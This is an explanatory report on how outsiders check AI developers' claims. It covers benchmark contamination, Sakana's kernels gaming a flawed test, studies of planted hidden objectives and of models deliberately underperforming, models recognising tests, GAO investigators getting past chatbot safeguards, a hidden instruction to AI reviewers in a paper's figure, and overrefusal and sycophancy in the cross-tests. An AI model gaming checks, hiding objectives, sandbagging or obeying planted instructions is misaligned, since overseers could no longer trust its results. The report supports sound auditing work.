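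Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues suspected memory as well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test that anyone could repeat:

1. Take a question from MATH-500 and delete the last 40% of its text.
2. Give the model the first 60% and let it continue.
3. Count how often it reproduces the missing text exactly, and how often it goes on to give the right answer to a question it has not fully seen.

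Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced it for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. The team repeated the test with a benchmark released after the Qwen2.5 models, to check whether Qwen was just better at guessing how mathematics questions end. Qwen completed none of those questions.

The team then wrote a program to generate long arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random and wrong rewards did not. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had seen much of MATH-500 during training. Memory may not explain all of the strange gains, since the programming habit could account for some of them.

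Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu compared the starting scores in several popular reinforcement-learning papers with scores that other people had measured for the same models. The papers' starting scores were often too low, in some cases because the grading program could not read the format of the model's answers before the reinforcement learning. Training that fixed the format then looked like an improvement in reasoning.

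These results came eight to ten months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024. The deleted-text test needed only black-box access, but the training experiments needed the weights. Alibaba had not published its training data, so outsiders could not search it for the 500 questions, which would have been a simpler and more conclusive test.

### Sakana's impossible speed-ups

Outsiders can find a mistake much faster when code is published. On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and improve kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. It also released thousands of kernels for others to use.

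Users tried the published kernels within a day. One, who posts on X as main_horse, reran a kernel with a listed speed-up of about 150 times and found it was about three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, gave the code to the company's o3-mini model and reported that it found a fault in 11 seconds.

The problem was in Sakana's test, which first ran PyTorch's version to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the two results. Some kernels allocated memory for their output and got a block that still contained PyTorch's answer. A kernel could then skip almost all of the calculation, leave the old answer in place and pass. It also recorded a very short run time because it did so little work.

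Sakana admitted the error almost at once, thanked main_horse and promised to revise the paper. In September 2025 it released a stricter set of tests, robust-kbench. The error could happen without anyone at Sakana being dishonest, because its system searched for anything that scored well, and exploiting a flaw in the test scored better than writing a good kernel. If Sakana had published only a table of speed-ups, without the kernels, readers would have had grounds for suspicion but no way to find the cause.

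### DeepSeek-R1's review and replications

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The main claim was that a model could learn to reason at length from automatic grading alone, without human examples of reasoning. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September 2025, along with the reports of eight reviewers. Few large language models had undergone similar review.

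The reviewers asked DeepSeek to say more about its training data, address possible contamination, test the model's safety and describe the model in less human terms. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation and a longer account of the data. It said it had removed about six million texts from the mathematics data alone because they might overlap with test questions, and admitted that its method could not catch reworded questions. It also put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the much more expensive base model R1 was built on. Asked about copying, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though its web data may have contained some.

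The review made the paper more complete, and readers can now see what DeepSeek did about contamination and where its method falls short. But the reviewers did not search the training data or inspect the company's accounts, so the figure of six million texts, the stated cost and the denial still rest on DeepSeek's word.

Replication tested the central claim more directly than the review did, and began months before the review ended. Within days of the release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used the same approach to train a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. The model learned to check and revise its attempts. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology got large gains in mathematics by training a model on about 8,000 problems. Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public effort to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had not released, including the training data and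 code.

Reproducing DeepSeek's full result was harder. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 30 on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 with a model of the same size. The team reached 50 only after making several changes, and concluded that the R1 paper had probably left out important details. It then published its code and data.

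Other outsiders found a fault in the algorithm itself. Two months after R1's release, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues noticed from the published equation that GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). A wrong answer of 1,000 words therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per word that a wrong answer of 100 words does, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1's answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues showed that some of that growth could come from the formula, and that the base model was already reflecting on its answers before any reinforcement learning.

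The Qwen results also weaken some of these replications, because most groups started from Qwen2.5 models. These models improve under almost any reward, so a rise in their mathematics scores is poor evidence that DeepSeek's method caused it. Pan's number puzzle is better evidence in this respect because it didn't come from a well-known benchmark.

### Google's chip-placement paper

In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google had used the method on its own AI chips. Those designs were confidential, so readers could not rerun the main comparison. Google also released no code until January 2022, when it published some of it.

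Andrew Kahng, a chip-design expert at the University of California, San Diego, had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* when the paper came out. His group then tried to replicate the work, reconstructing parts that were missing from the released code. It published its results in March 2023, 21 months after the paper. On the public chip designs it tested, simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones, usually did better than Google's method. The group also found that Google's code used starting positions from commercial design software, which the paper had not made clear.

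Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean rejected the comparison in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Kahng's group had not trained the model on other chips beforehand, which was central to the method, and had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. Kahng's group had skipped the earlier training partly because Google had not released a trained model or the chips it was trained on. Another critic, Igor Markov, argued that the original paper's evidence was too incomplete to support its claims. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and colleagues called this a conflict of interest, though they also had an interest in the outcome.

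*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023, and Kahng retracted the commentary. A year later the journal ended its investigation without retracting the paper and published an addendum, and Google released a trained model. By then the chip dispute had lasted more than three years. By contrast, testers of Reflection 70B needed only two days to establish that the posted weights did not match the claimed scores, because everyone had the same weights and the same questions. In the chip dispute, Google could attribute any failed replication to something the replicators had done differently, and the replicators could blame whatever Google had not released. An incomplete release can therefore keep a sound result under suspicion as well as protect an unsound one.

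### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A mathematical proof is different, because a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting or clarifying statements. It is unclear whether a reader or someone at OpenAI noticed the sign error first, so this isn't a confirmed catch by outsiders.

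Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but a count made after one day is a poor guide to the final error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. Some of the manuscripts also depend on one another. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the 62-page solution to one famous problem, whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. A mistake in either could invalidate it, just as the sign error invalidated the two dependent papers.

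Leech and colleagues counted that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in a language called Lean. The computer's check catches sign errors, but it confirms only the statement that somebody typed in. A person still has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed this for the whole collection. For some results this is easy. One 199-page manuscript restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, and an outsider has already rerun the computer's check.

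OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model works. For only ten of the results, it supplied the prompts and shortened summaries of the model's attempts. It called these summaries reasoning traces, a name Leech and colleagues consider spurious. OpenAI did state that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which implies a success rate of roughly 9%, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Outsiders can't confirm either claim from the manuscripts.

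A year earlier, outsiders had corrected a similar claim within days. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, The Decoder reported. Weil had relied on a public website that listed the problems as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, according to Bloom's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Weil deleted the post. The solutions were correct, but the claim that they were new was false.

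### Can AI do the checking?

Few people have time to read 722 manuscripts, and most published AI research is never replicated. AI could make both reading and replication much less work. The easiest task is to rerun published code and check whether it produces the published numbers. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton University, tests AI systems on this task using 90 papers. In September 2024 the best system completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved after correcting mistakes in the automatic grading, which brought Claude Opus 4.5's score to 95%.

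Replicating a paper is harder without its code. For *PaperBench* (2025), Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 machine-learning papers, divided each replication into small steps and worked with the papers' authors to decide what counted as success. The best model of early 2025 completed 21% of the steps. On a smaller set of three papers, doctoral students completed 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best model. Current models are far more capable, so these scores mainly show how hard the task was at the time.

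Finding errors by reading papers is a separate skill, and false alarms matter more there. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of them, but only 6% of the problems it reported were on the list. A user would have had to read about 15 reports that were not on the list for every one that was. Some of those 15 may have been right, since the papers could contain other errors.

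Results improved within months. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi, Yongchan Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and agreed that 263 (83%) were real. The system found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 per paper from NeurIPS 2025, most of them minor. The comparison with SPOT isn't exact, because Bianchi and colleagues counted small slips while SPOT counted only errors its creators already knew about.

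AI is also good at narrow checks that nobody would do by hand. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that one paper in 277 contained such references in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz considers the counts conservative. R&D World reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the 2,810 papers the team flagged, none of them because of the false references.

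Authors can also try to fool an AI checker. Nick Brown, who hunts for errors in scientific papers, found an instruction for AI reviewers to give a paper a good review, hidden in one of its figures in tiny type the same colour as the graph. A human reader would probably never see it, but a model that reads all the text in the file might obey it. Running many copies of one model would add little protection, because they would share the same weaknesses.

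### The faults nobody found

All of these cases are known because somebody found a fault and made it public. The time this took varied enormously.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | Time from release to published fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | Code | About 1 day |
| Reflection 70B | Weights | 2 days |
| Length bias in DeepSeek's algorithm | Method | 2 months |
| Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 | Weights | 10 months |
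| LAION-5B | Data | 21 months |
| Google's chip placement (disputed) | Method and part of the code | 21 months |

The two errors that outsiders caught fastest were in startling claims that they could test in an afternoon. People are likely to test a claimed speed-up of 150 times, but they might not have rerun the code for a claimed improvement of 5%. The faults in LAION-5B and the Qwen results took longer to find, even though thousands of people were using the material, because finding them required a deliberate search or an experiment that nobody had thought to run. Modest claims and little-used models probably receive much less attention, so their faults are less likely to appear in a list like this one.

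Biologists who count wild animals have a way of estimating how many they have missed, and software engineers have borrowed it for bugs. Suppose two teams search the same material independently. The first finds A faults, the second finds B, and C of these are the same. The total number of faults is then roughly

A × B ÷ C.

If one team finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same easy faults, which is likely when they use similar tools. AI developers' releases rarely get even one thorough search, let alone two that could be compared.

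LAION-5B was searched a second time, though not independently. Before releasing the cleaned list in August 2024, LAION compared the dataset's links with Stanford's findings and with records from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, including the 1,008 that Stanford's search had confirmed. Stanford's confirmed finds, which had led LAION to withdraw the dataset, were therefore less than half of the links removed. The second search could match only images and links that those organisations had already recorded.

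## What can outsiders find out about a model that stays closed?

Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights, training data and code of their leading models private. Most outsiders, including rival companies, have only black-box access to these models, which lets them test some claims well and others hardly at all.

### What black-box tests can establish

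A black-box test can prove that a behaviour occurs. If a chatbot gives a tester instructions it should have refused to give, one genuine transcript is enough proof, and other people can try the same prompt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the system itself, allows the same tests to be used on models of any design, and makes queries easy to repeat.

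Proving that a behaviour never occurs is much harder. A test run with no failures, such as the zero violations OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After n independent trials, that limit is about 3/n. A model that passes all 10,000 test conversations could therefore still fail about 30,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

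Even this limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase of four words, each from a list of 10,000. There are 10^16 possible phrases, so a tester who tried a million a day would need about 27 million years to try them all.

Outsiders can also learn little from outputs about why a model's behaviour changes. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in their test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tested non-primes and concluded that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". When Chen and colleagues added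 non-primes to their own test, they found a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. Outsiders had shown that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but only OpenAI knew what it had done to the model.

Black-box tests can sometimes reveal contamination, but they can't rule it out. Training leaves some traces in a model's outputs, such as Qwen2.5-Math's ability to complete benchmark questions. But a model that can't complete a question may still have been trained on it, for instance if the developer added a filter that blocks long quotations.

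Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. With the weights, they can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. With the developer's documents, code and data, they can examine how it built the model and decide what to test. Black-box access can still be the minimum, and the disagreement is mainly about which audits need more.

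### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of chatbots. The site converts votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that the first wins a vote is

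1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the time.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity. They found some developers testing unreleased models under false names. Meta had 27 such variants on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main site, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could compare its variants' scores, release the variant that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

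This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the model's true strength plus some random error, because a limited number of people have voted. The highest score tends to be the one that random error raised the most. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score among 27 equally good variants will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above their true strength.

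The standard deviation of a model's Arena score depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the model's share of wins has a standard deviation of √(0.25/3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about seven points on the Arena's scale, so the standard deviation of the score is about six points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best, in standard deviations | Gain in Arena points after 3,000 votes each |
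|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

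The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted on the released model. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that helping developers find their best model was good. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and the operators said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

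The operators have the stronger case on the size of the effect. Their figure of 11 points is close to the 14 that voting noise alone would produce. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger but inconsistent gains. Their paper reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

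The operators did less to answer the complaint about unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison criticised their first response for not addressing it. They later promised to label a new model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Singh and colleagues had asked them to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time, but the operators' plans included neither measure. A developer could therefore still test many variants and choose among them, and readers would not learn how the others had scored.

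Choosing a variant for its Arena score can also mislead customers when luck isn't involved. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the second-place score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it. Anyone with the public weights could find this mismatch, which would have been much harder to detect in a closed model.

Popular developers also get a supply of real users' prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not measure the gain on the Arena itself.

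### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, the company's research chief, as saying that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it use a lot of computing power on each problem. No other available model had passed 2%.

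Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. With roughly 300 problems, the margin of error on a score of 10% is three to four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Epoch suggested several explanations, which GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes in part. OpenAI might have used better scaffolding (the software that lets a model run code and make repeated attempts) or more computing power, and Epoch had used a newer version of the problem set. Dataconomy reports that the public o3 was also tuned for use in products and had less computing power than the version OpenAI tested in December. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

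Epoch's test therefore gave customers a more accurate idea of what to expect from o3, but it did not show that the 25% figure was false. To check that figure, Epoch would have needed the December model and OpenAI's settings, which OpenAI had not made public.

The benchmark's independence was also in question. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that the sponsor was an AI company, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

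OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and it could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. According to The Decoder, it had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, quoted by Search Engine Journal, believed o3's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch had not yet verified it. The 50 solutions were withheld to help check for contamination. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions it held, the model should do better on those 250 problems than on the other 50. But with a sample of only 50, this comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. If o3 scored 25% on the 250 problems, it would have to score about 12% or lower on the 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

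Models have since improved so much that a 25% score is no longer impressive. Epoch declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

### The US government's covert tests

Epoch had to test the product that OpenAI served, but OpenAI knew who Epoch was. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, hid their identity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used chatbots, that spring. They wanted to find out whether ordinary users could get help planning an attack.

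GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving explosives and two to a scenario involving the electrical grid. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes how the tests worked:

1. The investigators opened individual accounts and posed as people with little knowledge of AI.
2. They started with prepared prompts from published research, which failed on all four chatbots.
3. They then improvised, using common methods of getting round safeguards.
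4. They stopped when a chatbot produced information that looked usable, or after 24 working hours without it.

All four chatbots produced such information in under 12 hours. GAO checked it through research, interviews with experts and visits to places the chatbots had suggested. The information was not new, but GAO said the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests measured how long the same investigators would have taken without a chatbot.

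Every chatbot had safeguards that refused some requests, removed some material or triggered action against an account. One company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused the deletions.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and told GAO that three had fallen short of its current policies. That result is compatible with GAO's finding, because a user needs only a few bad replies. If each reply independently had a 3 in 325 chance of falling short, a user who got 100 replies would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one such reply. But replies are not independent. A persistent user builds on whatever worked before, which probably raises the risk.

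Four successes in four attempts is strong evidence that the safeguards were unreliable against a determined tester. If the four attempts were comparable, the true success rate for such testers would be at least 47%, with 95% confidence. But GAO did not say which company's chatbot gave which result, so its report can't be used to rank the companies. GAO also could not check every step of the plans because of safety and time constraints, and whether an attack would have worked depends on much else. The companies had changed their products by the time GAO released the report on 18 November 2026. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the companies generally said they were still improving their safeguards.

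### Looking for a planted objective

GAO's investigators knew what they were looking for, but an auditor may have to find out whether a model has a hidden aim that nobody has described. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could do this.

Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contained chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks. Afterwards the model also exploited quirks that they had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever its training data suggested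 reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, which is closer to the access some evaluators get inside a company. All three found the objective, using methods that included searching the data, questioning the model and applying sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find it.

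This supports the case for giving auditors more access, but the experiment was very small, with only four teams. The teams had different members as well as different access, and a black-box team with an even chance of success would fail half the time. The experiment also can't separate the value of weights from the value of data, because the successful teams had both. The data was unusually helpful because it contained the invented documents that described the quirks, and a real developer's data might contain nothing so explicit.

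A later experiment gave less encouraging results for auditors with greater access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately score below their real ability. One team prepared five models, some of which did this, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined internal activity showed more promise but were also unreliable.

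Retraining worked best, and training on even one correct answer restored an underperforming model's full ability. However, retraining sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any ability, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding some. This matters only if the auditor is accusing a developer's model of hiding its ability, rather than just measuring how capable it is. Either way, the auditor has to retrain the model, which ordinary access to a closed model may not allow.

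### Models that change, disappear or recognise tests

A closed model can change between a test and an attempt to repeat it, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The developer can also withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about 100 research papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI agreed to keep the model available to them. Without access to the same model, other researchers can't tell whether a failed replication means the original result was wrong.

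Independent testing sites can also drop models. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Dropping models makes the scores less reliable, because the remaining models are no longer compared with the same opponents. LMArena, which runs the site, said it would mark retired models clearly.

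Even if the model stays the same, it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Much stronger models have since replaced it and would probably score higher.

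A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. A black-box tester has trouble finding out whether it does, because developers often hide or summarise the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Testers can make their prompts look more like ordinary use, as GAO's undercover investigators did, but a more realistic test of dangerous behaviour also looks more like real misuse to the developer.

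### Bans, safe harbours and flaw reports

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards. This gives companies a way to stop real attackers, but it also prohibits much of what safety researchers do. Researchers may have to break the rules to find a flaw, which could lead to them losing their accounts or being sued.

The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near-copies of film stills. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that the company had also banned the new accounts Southen created to continue the work. A ban like this can end a study before anyone has checked its results.

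Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, developers could let universities or other independent bodies approve applicants, or give banned researchers a proper appeal. More than 350 people, including researchers, signed a letter supporting the idea. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours to California, arguing that third-party evaluators can reveal more than developers choose to disclose.

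Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Software companies have long had procedures for reporting security flaws, but many AI flaws are not security flaws in the usual sense. A chatbot that encourages self-harm, for example, may be working exactly as its code specifies. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the model version and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
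- Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them.
- A central body should pass reports to every company affected, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways around particular safeguards. These schemes can be narrow, though, and don't always let researchers publish. OpenAI's 2025 reward for defeating the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent was open only to approved applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

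The broadest commitment is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

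The developers choose these evaluators using criteria they write and publish themselves. Researchers who are rejected or never apply have only the protection of the company's ordinary terms.

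## Do rival developers check one another's claims?

Rival developers are better equipped to test a closed model than most academics are. They train similar models, know where such models tend to fail, and have the staff and computing power to test them on a large scale. They can also win customers by showing that a competitor's claim is false. Staff at rival companies had a part in two of the cases described earlier, Sakana's kernels and the replication of DeepSeek-R1.

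But a rival also benefits from exaggerating a fault, and can choose tests that favor its own model. It may refuse to explain how it found a problem because doing so would reveal its methods.

A company can lose sales by reporting a rival's fault. Suppose a report costs a competitor $100 million in sales, and a quarter of that money goes to the company that published it. If the report also makes customers warier of AI in general, and the publisher loses $10 million of its own sales, it still gains $15 million. But if customers suspect that the publisher's models have the same fault, and it loses $40 million, it ends up $15 million worse off than if it had stayed silent. Rivals therefore have good reason to expose a fault only when they don't share it. Contamination may be a fault they share. No company in the transparency index published enough to rule it out, so one that accused another would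 invite the same question about itself.

### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' programs send prompts to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interrupted the tests. Each company still had only black-box access to models the other already sold, and neither got the other's weights, training data or unreleased models. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

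| OpenAI's test | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both had a perfect score, as did o3 |
| Following the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Factual questions without web access | Refused as many as 70% |
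| 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3; Opus 4 did worse, as did o4-mini |

The refusals show why it helps to have someone else's tests. The Claude models made fewer factual errors than o3 mainly because they answered less often. On one set of questions, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. For example, a model that refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets half of the others wrong makes 15 errors and gives 15 right answers. A model that answers all 100 with the same accuracy makes 50 errors but also gives 50 right answers.

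Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned. Anthropic's main concern was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including ones for detailed instructions on making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have.

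OpenAI said that these findings broadly matched its own research priorities, so the exercise seems to have confirmed known weaknesses more than it uncovered new ones. OpenAI staff also discovered, by reading the answers, that the company's automatic grader often marked tactful refusals as failures. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader counted this as giving in. The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude, so a company that tested only its own models might not have noticed them.

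The tests may also have been too easy for Claude. OpenAI had developed almost all of the deception scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models, and human testers had written the conflicting instructions to defeat particular OpenAI models. Tests built this way are likely to miss weaknesses that only a rival's model has. A model with a true failure rate of about 3% could also still get a perfect result in one deception scenario. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and exact comparisons.

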